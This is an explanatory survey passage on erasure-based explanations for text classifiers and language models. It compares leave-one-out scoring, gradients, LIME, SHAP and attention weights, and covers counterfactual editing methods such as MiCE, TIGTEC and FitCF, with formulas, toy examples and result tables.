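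Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider this test the most valid of the alternatives they reviewed, but they warn that a classifier may behave very differently on texts without the planted word. A method that passes the test can find a strong shortcut of a known kind, but it may still incorrectly explain the classifier's decision on an ordinary film review, where the evidence is usually weaker and more spread out.

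### A case from dementia screening

For most real classifiers, researchers can't set in advance which words the classifier will use. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One of them, DAPF, adds a sentence about the patient's diagnosis that contains a mask symbol, and bases its decision on the word BERT predicts for the mask. The other two use a standard classification layer, and one of them also adds the diagnosis sentence.

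Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked the words with Integrated Gradients and tested the rankings by deletion and insertion. Masking words that supposedly support "dementia" should lower its probability, and restoring them should raise it. In this table, positive numbers mean that the probability moved as expected:

| Classifier | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
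| DAPF | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Standard | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Standard | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Standard, with added sentence | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Standard, with added sentence | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

DAPF was the most accurate, at 82.9% compared with 80.8% for each of the other two, but on 48 test transcripts that is a difference of about one person. Its explanations were the least faithful. Restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia made the classifier less likely to predict it. The added sentence alone can't be the cause, because the standard classifier with the same sentence did not have this problem. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that masking half of a transcript creates a very unusual text, but the insertion effect was already negative at 5%.

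The highest-ranked words for DAPF included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture, and everyday words such as "something" and "well". The insertion results don't support any explanation of why a patient with dementia would say "something" more often, though a clinician could easily invent one.

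## How do erasure methods compare with gradients, LIME, Shapley values and attention?

Several popular explanation methods are related to erasure, but they differ from leave-one-out scoring in how much of a word they remove and which other words are present. Integrated Gradients, which the dementia study used to rank words, gradually changes the input from a blank to the whole transcript and tracks how the output responds, instead of removing one word at a time. Attention weights are an exception because they involve no removal.

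### Fading words instead of erasing them

The simplest gradient method in common use gives each word the score

score(*xᵢ*) = *eᵢ* · ∂*z*/∂*eᵢ*

where *eᵢ* is the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) and *z* is the logit. The gradient ∂*z*/∂*eᵢ* is the rate at which the logit changes as those numbers change. Multiplying it by the embedding estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the rate stays constant all the way. In a linear classifier the estimate is exact and equals the leave-one-out score with a zero vector. One ordinary run and one backward pass produce the scores for every word, however long the text is.

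The assumption fails where the output has levelled off. Words in the toy classifier are either present or absent, so computing a gradient requires extending the rule to values in between. Suppose that *g* and *w* represent "great" and "wonderful", each ranging from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and that the bonus is 3 × (*g* + *w* − *gw*). This matches the original rule when both values are 0 or 1. The slope for "great" is 3 × (1 − *w*), which is zero in the full review because "wonderful" is present and *w* is 1. The gradient gives both words a score of zero for the same reason that leave-one-out scoring does.

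Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *b*, such as a row of mask symbols, to the actual text *e*:

score(*xᵢ*) = (*eᵢ* − *bᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*z*/∂*eᵢ* d*t*, with the gradient taken at *b* + *t*(*e* − *b*)

In the toy review, both dials rise together from 0 to 1. At point *t* the slope for "great" is 3 × (1 − *t*), which averages 1.5. The scores of all the words add up to the full text's logit minus the baseline's. In practice the sum is approximate, because programs check only a limited number of points on the path (Huang and Chan used 16). Choosing a baseline also raises the same problem as choosing a replacement rule, and the intermediate points don't correspond to any text.

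### Erasing words in random groups

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with random words missing:

*g*(*x*′) = *φ*₀ + Σ *φⱼ* *x*′*ⱼ*

where *x*′*ⱼ* is 1 if word *j* is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients *φⱼ* are the words' scores. Copies that resemble the original text count for more in the fit.

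For simplicity, suppose all copies count equally and each word stays with probability *q*. "Great" adds 3 to the toy logit only in copies without "wonderful", so its coefficient is 3 × (1 − *q*). The coefficient is 1.5 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.3 when *q* is 0.9, and it approaches the leave-one-out score of zero as *q* approaches 1. A LIME score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings that produced it.

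A Shapley value averages a word's effect over all sets of other words. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built the explanation method SHAP on it in 2017. For a text with a set *N* of *n* words,

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*z*(*S* with *i*) − *z*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of words that doesn't include *i*. This is the same as writing the review one word at a time in a random order, noting how much the logit rises when word *i* arrives, and averaging over all orders. "Great" adds 3 if it arrives before "wonderful" and nothing if it arrives later. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

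| Word | Leave-one-out | Gradient × embedding | Integrated Gradients | LIME, half the words kept | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| wonderful | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| cast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dull | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| music, plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The logit is 1.5 for the full review and −1 for an empty one, a gap of 2.5. Shapley values always sum to this gap, but leave-one-out scores miss the 3 points that the words of praise jointly add.

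Shapley values can also fail to show whether a classifier needs both words or just one. In the variant of the toy classifier that gives the bonus only if both words of praise are present, "great" adds 3 when it comes after "wonderful", which happens in half of the orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.5, the same as in the original classifier, which needs only one of the words. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two classifiers: each word scores 0 in the original and 3 in the variant. Computing both kinds of score is therefore more informative than computing only one.

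A word's Shapley value also shrinks as more words share the credit. If any one of seven words of praise were enough to add the bonus of 3, and a review contained all seven, each would have a Shapley value of 3/7, or 0.43. "Cast" would then rank above every word of praise, even though the label depends on praise alone.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every possible set of words. That means 64 runs for the toy review, but about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for a text of 200 words. SHAP's usual version for classifiers of any kind estimates them with a regression like LIME's, in which a copy that keeps *s* of *m* words has the weight

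(*m* − 1) / [C(*m*, *s*) × *s* × (*m* − *s*)]

where C(*m*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words out of *m*. For the toy review, the weight is 0.167 for a copy with one word or five and 0.028 for a copy with three, so nearly empty and nearly complete texts dominate the fit. Even with sampling, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cost on long texts as a limit on large-scale use.

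### A contest with equal budgets

Hase and colleagues compared search methods with LIME and Integrated Gradients on BERT classifiers, using 500 test texts from each dataset. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation, counting both forward and backward passes.

The winner, parallel local search, starts ten searches from random sets of words. Each search repeatedly tries a slightly different set that it hasn't tried before and moves to it only if the score improves. Random search is cruder: it draws random sets of the permitted size and returns the best. These are the results for classifiers that had learned to handle missing words through Counterfactual Training, in percentage points:

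| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sufficiency (lower is better)* | | | | |
| SNLI | 32.9 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 9.1 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −3.0 | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 |
| FEVER | 5.0 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | 4.7 | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 |
| *Comprehensiveness (higher is better)* | | | | |
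| SNLI | 43.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 12.2 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 20.9 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 13.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 11.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

(Evidence Inference contains questions about medical trials, and FEVER contains claims to check against a text.)

In 10 comparisons that include ordinary classifiers, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9, by as much as 21.5 points. Random search has an advantage because it computes the score of every set it draws and keeps the best one, while LIME fits its coefficients without using that score. On comprehensiveness, where good sets seem harder to find by chance, LIME beat random search in 7 of 10 comparisons.

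The comparison is good evidence about how to find a high-scoring set of words on a fixed budget. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the searches optimised the same measures used to rank the methods. The searches also don't measure how much each word in the set matters, and finding a set of a different size requires a new search.

### SEDC against LIME-C and SHAP-C

A word ranking can also help find a set of words whose erasure changes the decision. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) adapted LIME and SHAP to do this in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*. Their methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, score all the words using 5,000 altered copies of the text, then erase words from the top of the ranking until the label changes.

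On the toy review, the Shapley ranking gives the explanation {"great", "wonderful"}, whereas SEDC's first explanation also contained "cast". LIME-C finds the same pair when each copy of the review keeps half its words. When each copy keeps 90% of them, LIME-C ranks "cast" above both "great" and "wonderful" and erases it first.

Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on ten behavioural datasets, such as Facebook likes, and three text datasets. An explanation could contain up to 30 words or other items.

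| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases explained, linear classifiers | 99.31% | 98.55% | 97.28% |
| Cases explained, nonlinear classifiers | 88.67% | 92.69% | 90.64% |
| Cases explained, Facebook likes, nonlinear | 70.33% | 93.67% | 90.00% |
| Average set size, Facebook likes, nonlinear | 8.34 | 3.59 | 4.13 |
| Median time, newsgroup posts, nonlinear | 0.10 s | 1.94 s | 2.39 s |

The Facebook results show the benefit of erasing items in groups. When no single erasure changes the score, SEDC has no basis for choosing which set to extend, but LIME and SHAP use many copies in which several redundant items are missing together. The gap was also wide on LibimSeTi, another behavioural dataset, where SEDC explained 77.33% of cases with a nonlinear classifier and LIME-C explained 91.33%. On the text collections, however, all three methods explained nearly every case, and with nonlinear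 classifiers their median set was a single word.

SEDC was usually much faster, because it stops as soon as erasing a word or two changes the label. Its time grows with the size of the set of words it has to erase, while LIME-C takes about as long for a hard case as for an easy one. The random copies also cause problems. LIME-C and SHAP-C can return different sets when run again, and SHAP-C explained only 75% of cases in a fraud dataset because its coefficients were all zero for the rest. Increasing the number of copies from 5,000 to 7,000 raised that figure to as much as 100%.

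### Attention weights on trial

Attention looks like a ready-made explanation. In the text classifiers of the late 2010s, an attention layer gave each token a weight

*αᵢ* = exp(*uᵢ* · *c*) / Σ exp(*uⱼ* · *c*)

where the network computes *uᵢ* from its internal representation of the token and learns *c* during training. The layer then passes on the weighted average of the representations. The weights add up to 1 and cost nothing extra, and many papers displayed them as coloured highlights.

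Attention weights have limits as explanations. A weight can't be negative, so it can't mark "dull" as evidence against the label. Earlier layers also mix information from neighbouring words into each word's representation, so a large weight on "wonderful" may reflect information from other words.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that leave-one-out scores and gradients agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention weights. They then shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and concluded that the originals could not be relied on to explain the prediction faithfully.

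Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand for a single text don't belong to any trained model. A second possible explanation also doesn't refute the first, because attention may offer one explanation among several.

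They also tested LSTM classifiers with all attention weights forced to be equal. The F1 score (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb reviews. If a classifier barely needs attention, changing the weights can't reveal much about its decisions. In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions using different attention. But on medical records of anaemia patients, those alternative weights worked as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

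This reply shows that attention weights carry information about which words are useful, but not that a particular prediction depended on the highlighted words, because the simpler network is a different classifier. A weak correlation with leave-one-out scores doesn't prove that attention explains predictions badly, either. If a network attended equally to "great" and "wonderful" in the toy review, its attention weights would disagree with the leave-one-out scores and would be the better explanation.

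Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this problem by erasing several items together. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the rest of the classifier again. This test is lenient because it checks only whether the weights identify what matters to the layers after attention. With networks that weigh whole sentences, the label stayed the same in 84–90% of texts whether they erased the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. They suspected that the sentences were redundant, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

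They then erased items in order of attention weight until the label changed. This often took fewer erasures than a random order, but erasing by gradient worked better. In 10 of 16 models, it gave a smaller decision-changing set than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Attention weights are therefore an unreliable way to look for such sets in classifiers of this kind. Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova went further in 2020. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), they asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other importance measures already exist.

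### The same methods on language models

Results from 2026 suggest that the 2019 finding that gradients beat attention does not carry over to every model and task. Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations with random sets of tokens. On SST-2 with deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients for all seven language models (for Qwen 2.5-7B, 68.4% against 55.4%). The gap was smaller on longer IMDb reviews. The replacement rule could also reverse the order. On e-SNLI, with gaps filled from other texts, gradients reached 83.4% for Llama 3.2 and attention 42.6%.

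Huang and Chan's comparison, which equalises the amount of text each method keeps, produced no clear winner either. It covered a Llama and a Mistral model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three classification and two writing tasks. On sufficiency, most methods had almost the same average, and all beat random scores. On comprehensiveness, random scores had a higher average than attention in one model and than gradient × embedding in the other. Value Zeroing, which erases a token by setting its internal representation to zero, also averaged below random scores in one model. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, by 0.003 in one of them.

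*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* tested occlusion (another name for leave-one-out scoring), LIME, two gradient methods and ReAgent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives, on six language models. Its own averaging score usually matched or beat these methods. But the test used seven prompts, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and written answers instead of labels, so it is weak evidence about text classification. *Learning to Explain* (2025), which is more relevant, trains a simpler stand-in for the language model on 2,000 labeled examples per task and reports better scores than SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on most measures. However, a stand-in can produce the same label as the original model for different reasons, so its explanations still need checking against the original.

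### Training a network to do the masking

Another way to save runs is to train a model in advance, as Li and colleagues did with a policy for erasing words. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, train a separate network, the Explainer, to give each token a value between 0 and 1. These values form a mask that is multiplied with the token embeddings, which weakens unimportant tokens without removing them. Training rewards the Explainer when the classifier still predicts the right label with the mask but is uncertain with the inverted mask, which shows only what the original mask hid. It also penalises masks that reveal too much or change abruptly from one token to the next.

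They tested this on a classifier that identifies organisms from DNA, which it processes as tokens, much like words. Its accuracy in identifying the genus was 71.7% on complete sequences, 69.9% with the masks and 5.7% with the inverted masks. However, the masks kept much of the input, with an average value of 0.73. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 cut the accuracy to 40.9%, which suggests that the classifier was still using many of the faded tokens and that they were not irrelevant.

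The Explainer saves a lot of time for anyone with many texts. It took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train, then processed 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence for each level of classification, so training the Explainer took as long as about 2,200 LIME explanations. Berman and colleagues expect the method to work on ordinary text but have not yet shown that it does.

### Asking the model for its key words

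A language model can be asked which words decided its answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, compared such answers with erasure. They asked Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, to judge the sentiment of tweets and name the single most important word. Then they replaced that word with "[REDACTED]" and asked for the sentiment again. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the label changed in 12.4% of cases when they replaced the word the model had named, and in 34.2% when they replaced the word with the highest leave-one-out score.

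The second figure is close to the most any method could achieve. With two labels, if there is a word whose erasure changes the label, erasing the word with the highest leave-one-out score will change it. So in about two thirds of the tweets no single word was decisive, and the model identified a decisive word in roughly a third of the rest.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models on 50,000 words selected using leave-one-out scoring. On new tweets, the share of named words that changed the label rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the one with 13 billion parameters. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead had almost no effect. The models also improved when they could name several words, although on news topics the smaller model fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

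*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* tested a remedy that needs less computation, using GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B. The models first rewrote a review to reverse its sentiment, then named the key words with both versions available. For three words on SST-2, GPT-4o's decision-changing rate rose from 0.81 to as much as 0.85, a difference of four reviews out of 100. The paper gives no rate for randomly chosen words.

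*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations are faithful, but it also objects to testing them by removing words, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt and even a missing comma can change its output. Both problems are real, but the test is still worth using. Researchers can repeat each run or read the label's probability directly, and they can compare the effect of removing the named words with that of removing random ones to allow for the model's general sensitivity.

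### Choosing a method

The practical differences come down to cost and access:

| Method | Access required | Passes for a text of 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | 201 |
| Gradient × embedding | Inside of the model | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Inside of the model | Often 16–50 of each |
| LIME or sampled Shapley values | Outputs | Often 1,000–5,000 |
| Greedy search for a six-word set | Outputs | 1,185 |
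| Attention weights | Inside of the model | 1 |
| Trained masker | Inside of the model, plus training | 1, by the masker |
| Self-named key words | A prompt | 1 |

Sampled Shapley values are the safest single choice for ranking words in repetitive texts, if thousands of model runs are feasible. Adding leave-one-out scores takes little extra computation and helps show whether high-ranking words substitute for each other or work only together.

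SEDC is a sensible first method to try for finding a set of words whose erasure changes the decision, because it is fast and optimal for linear classifiers with two labels. If erasing single words leaves the score unchanged, LIME-C is more likely to succeed. Either method may return unnecessary words, so the clean-up pass is worth the few extra runs.

When saving compute matters most, gradient × embedding can screen a large number of texts, and erasing the top words together checks each result with one more run. A trained masker makes sense for thousands of texts of the same kind. Asking the model to name the words behind its decision also takes little compute, but those words need the same check.

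Erasure, LIME and SHAP work without access to the inside of the model, whereas gradients, attention and trained maskers require it. When a service returns only a label and no probability, every leave-one-out score for the toy review is zero, because no single erasure changes the label. LIME can still use the labels by counting "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0. With half the words kept, "great" and "wonderful" each get a coefficient of 0.5 and all the others get 0.

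## How are erased words turned into minimal counterfactual edits?

Erasing words can show what a label depended on, but the remaining text is seldom something a person would write. *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2024) compares explanations of a classifier's label for the sentence "This is one of Polanski's best films." SEDC masked the last three words, leaving "This is one of" and three mask symbols. This shows that those words mattered, but not which words would have produced the opposite label. One of the paper's own methods returned "This is one of Polanski's worst films", which does get the opposite label.

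Erasing words also leaves open which other label the explanation is about. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) argue that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose someone asks a system where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and it answers "the drawer". Deleting "not" from the question would explain why it didn't answer "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" would explain why it didn't answer "in the laundry hamper".

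### From a gap to a rewrite

The usual way of making such edits has five steps:

1. Rank the tokens by how much they support the label, using any attribution method.
2. Mask the highest-ranked tokens.
3. Have a language model fill the gaps, usually after telling it which label the new text should get.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. If the label hasn't changed, try other words or mask more tokens.
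5. Run the clean-up pass, which restores the original words wherever the new label stays.

Here is the toy review on its way to "negative", with the words ranked by Shapley value and the top three masked:

| Step | Text | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | great cast, wonderful music, dull plot | 0.818 | positive |
| Mask three words | ___ ___, ___ music, dull plot | 0.119 | negative |
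| Fill the gaps | weak acting, forgettable music, dull plot | 0.119 | negative |
| Restore "cast" | weak cast, forgettable music, dull plot | 0.182 | negative |
| Try restoring "great" | great cast, forgettable music, dull plot | 0.818 | positive |
| Try restoring "wonderful" | weak cast, wonderful music, dull plot | 0.818 | positive |

Only "cast" can be restored, so the finished edit is "weak cast, forgettable music, dull plot". Masking by leave-one-out scores would have started with "cast", "great" and "music", and the remaining "wonderful" would have kept the label positive.

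MiCE, TIGTEC and FitCF, the three systems described below, leave out the clean-up pass, so their edits can include changes that weren't needed to change the label. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this about MiCE.

When several words are missing, the order of filling matters because the new words have to fit together. Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, fill one gap at a time and start where the language model is most certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

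*H* = −Σ *q*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

where *q*(*w*) is the probability of the word *w* in that gap. If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives four words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, so that gap waits until its neighbours provide more context. Betti and colleagues found that this order produced more fluent text than filling from left to right, especially in long texts.

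### Measuring the quality of an edit

Four measures are common:

- **Flip rate** is the share of texts for which the method's edit changes the label.
- **Share of words changed** is the smallest number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to get from the original to the edit, divided by the length of the original. For the finished toy edit it is 2/6, or 33%. It can exceed 100% if the edit is longer than the original.
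- **Fluency** usually means perplexity, which is exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | earlier words)) for a text of *t* words. A language model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Lower values mean more predictable text.
- **Closeness in meaning** is the similarity between two lists of numbers that a separate network computes from the original and the edit.

A method can easily do well on one measure while doing badly on another. Rewriting the toy review as "I did not enjoy this film" changes the label and reads well, but keeps nothing of the original. Masking two words changes as little as the finished edit does, but the result isn't fluent. Closeness in meaning even conflicts with the purpose of the edit, since turning praise into criticism has to alter the meaning. Bhan and colleagues point out that a sentiment classifier's internal representations of two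 texts are similar if the texts express the same sentiment, whatever their topics. Measuring closeness with those representations would penalise edits that successfully change the sentiment.

Very low perplexity isn't necessarily good, because a language model can make a clumsy original more fluent while editing it. Ross and colleagues therefore divide a language model's error on the edited text by its error on the original, and aim for a ratio of 1.

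### MiCE: searching for how much to mask

MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) first trains T5, a language model that can fill in missing stretches of text, to act as an editor. Ross and colleagues take the classifier's training texts, mask the 20–55% of tokens with the largest gradients, put the label in front, and train T5 to restore the missing words. The editor thus learns which words go with which label.

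To edit a new text, MiCE puts the desired label in front of it and uses binary search to find the smallest share of tokens to mask, between 0% and 55%. The search starts at 27.5%. If any of the editor's 15 attempts to fill the gaps changes the label, MiCE masks fewer tokens in the next trial; otherwise it masks more. After four trials, it either has a successful edit or starts another round from the three most promising texts. Three rounds allow up to 420 rewrites of a single text.

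Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers based on RoBERTa. On film reviews from IMDb, it changed every prediction and 17.3% of the words. On newsgroup posts in six categories, it changed 99.2% of the predictions and 26.1% of the words. The hardest task was RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, where it changed 91.5% of the predictions and 33.1% of the words. The fluency ratio was between 0.968 and 0.981 on all three.

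With so many attempts, changing the label is easy. On IMDb, an editor given no labels, in training or afterwards, changed the classifier's decision for 99.4% of reviews, but it had to change 36.9% of the words, more than twice as many as the full method. Small edits are therefore better evidence of a good method than a high flip rate.

MiCE's edits also differ from people's. On 76 reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion, MiCE changed slightly more of the text (17.9% against 14.9%), but it changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. The low overlap isn't a fault in itself, because MiCE's edits are meant to change the classifier's prediction rather than the review's meaning. It shows that one text can have several quite different small edits. MiCE took about 15 seconds per edit for a review of 230 tokens.

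### TIGTEC: one word at a time

TIGTEC replaces single tokens and never masks a whole group at once. It ranks the tokens by attention weights or SHAP, masks each of the four most important in turn, and asks a BERT-type model for the 50 likeliest words in each gap. For every resulting text *x*′ it computes

cost = −[*p*(target label | *x*′) − *α* · *d*(*x*, *x*′)]

where *d* = (1 − *s*) / 2 and *s* is the closeness in meaning between *x*′ and the original *x*. The four cheapest texts for each gap go forward. TIGTEC accepts a text if the target label's probability is far enough past the boundary, which with two labels and the published margin of 0.15 means at least 0.65. The others join a queue, and the search continues from the cheapest text in it. Bhan and colleagues describe this as a form of beam search, but the queue also lets TIGTEC return to an earlier candidate, as SEDC does.

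The penalty for changing the meaning is weaker than the formula suggests. With the published *α* of 0.3, a text whose closeness to the original is zero loses only 0.15, which a 0.15 gain in probability offsets. The edits probably stay close to the original mainly because the method changes one word at a time and stops early.

Bhan and colleagues compared TIGTEC with other systems, including Polyjuice and CLOSS, on 1,000 IMDb reviews of at most 100 words, using a DistilBERT classifier. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to produce general rewrites such as negations. CLOSS searches through plausible substitutions using the classifier's gradients.

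| Method | Flip rate | Words changed | Closeness in meaning | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 1.35 |
| TIGTEC, attention | 98.2% | 4.2% | 96.8% | 1.25 |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% | 95.4% | 1.47 |
| TIGTEC, SHAP | 92.7% | 4.5% | 96.1% | 1.24 |
| Polyjuice | 60.8% | 72.2% | 55.6% | 1.09 |

No method is best on every measure. Polyjuice has the perplexity closest to the original's, but it changes most of the text and often fails to change the label. TIGTEC had two advantages in this comparison. It produced three edits per review, of which the table includes only the one closest in meaning, while MiCE and CLOSS produced one. Its search also optimises the kind of closeness that the table reports. Neither advantage is likely to explain why MiCE changed four times as many words as TIGTEC. A likelier reason is that T5, which MiCE uses, can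 replace a gap with a phrase of any length, whereas TIGTEC swaps one token for another.

In TIGTEC, a good ranking of tokens mainly makes the edits smaller. The method succeeded 92.0% of the time when it chose tokens at random, compared with 96.2% when it ranked them by attention and 95.6% by SHAP. But random choice changed 9.4% of the words, compared with 4.2% and 4.4% for the two rankings.

### FitCF: giving the important words to a language model

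A large language model can write the whole edit. The simplest approach is to prompt it to name the important words and then change them, but it may name words that aren't in the text. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus et al., 2025) found this in 64.5% of news articles with Llama3-8B. *FITCF* therefore takes the important words from a BERT classifier, using gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP, and puts them in the prompt.

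FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. It sorts the dataset into clusters of similar texts, picks texts near the centre of each cluster and has the language model edit them. It then discards the edits that didn't change the BERT classifier's label. The remaining pairs of originals and edits go into the prompt for the text of interest, ten for news articles and eight for film reviews.

With Llama3-8B, FitCF's flip rate was 94–96% on news and 99.8–100% on film reviews. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, did worse on news. The table shows its results there, including versions of FitCF with one part removed:

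| | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, full FitCF | 77.0% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Flip rate, no important words | 41.5% | 37.5% | 40.7% | 37.0% |
| Flip rate, examples not checked | 34.0% | 40.5% | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| Flip rate, half as many examples | 13.5% | 15.5% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Words changed, full FitCF | 99% | 33% | 35% | 34% |
| Comprehensiveness of the attributions | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

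The number of examples made the largest difference. Leaving out the important words lowered the score by 2 to 5 points with three of the attribution methods and by 35.5 points with gradients.

Wang and colleagues also report that more faithful attributions were associated with better edits. On news articles, ranking the four attribution methods by sufficiency gave the same order as ranking them by edit quality. On film reviews, comprehensiveness and agreement with leave-one-out scores were better predictors of edit quality. This is weak evidence that a more accurate list of important words leads to better edits, though the idea is plausible. Four methods have only 24 possible rankings, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and comparing several measures on two datasets made a chance match more likely. In the table above, the least faithful method has the highest flip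 rate, although it achieved this by changing almost as many words as the articles contained.

In FitCF, the important words came from BERT, but the language model that wrote each edit also judged whether the label had changed. The flip rates therefore show how often the edits changed the language model's own classification, not how often they would change BERT's. Someone using FitCF to explain a classifier would have to check every finished edit with that classifier.

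### Comparisons by outside researchers

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) tested five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. In one of these, QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. HotFlip, an older method designed to attack classifiers, picks the most effective substitutions without regard to how they read. FIZLE prompts a language model, GPT-4-Turbo in this study, to make the edit. Its guided version first prompts the model to identify the important words.

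| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Similarity, SST-2 | Perplexity, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

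(Similarity is 1 minus a normalised count of the changes, so higher values mean smaller edits.)

The language models wrote more fluent edits, and the methods with access to gradients changed the label more reliably. McAleese and Keane suggest that on data such as QNLI, a method may need gradients to identify which tokens matter. Much of the gap in reliability could also arise because CLOSS queries the classifier throughout its search, while FIZLE writes an edit without using the classifier's output. GPT-4-Turbo may have correctly changed whether the sentence answers the question, while BERT wrongly kept its original label. TIGTEC's 92.7% success rate with SHAP, which needs only the classifier's outputs, suggests that repeatedly checking edits against the classifier can work well without gradients, at least on film reviews.

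Delaunay and colleagues asked whether complicated generators are worth using. Some methods, such as xSPELLS and cfGAN, convert the text into a list of numbers (its position in a "latent space"), change the numbers slightly and convert them back into text. The researchers' own method, Growing Net, replaces words directly. It makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each with a related word from WordNet, a dictionary that records links such as synonyms and opposites. If no copy's label changes, it replaces two words per copy, then three. Growing Language does the same with words that are similar according to a language model.

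These are the flip rates for a DistilBERT classifier, with 100 texts per dataset:

| Method | Fake news headlines | Spam messages | Film reviews | Seconds per film review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 100% | 56% | 98% | 21 |
| Growing Net | 88% | 84% | 90% | 9 |
| Growing Language | 77% | 17% | 92% | 65 |
| Polyjuice | 21% | 16% | 29% | 29 |
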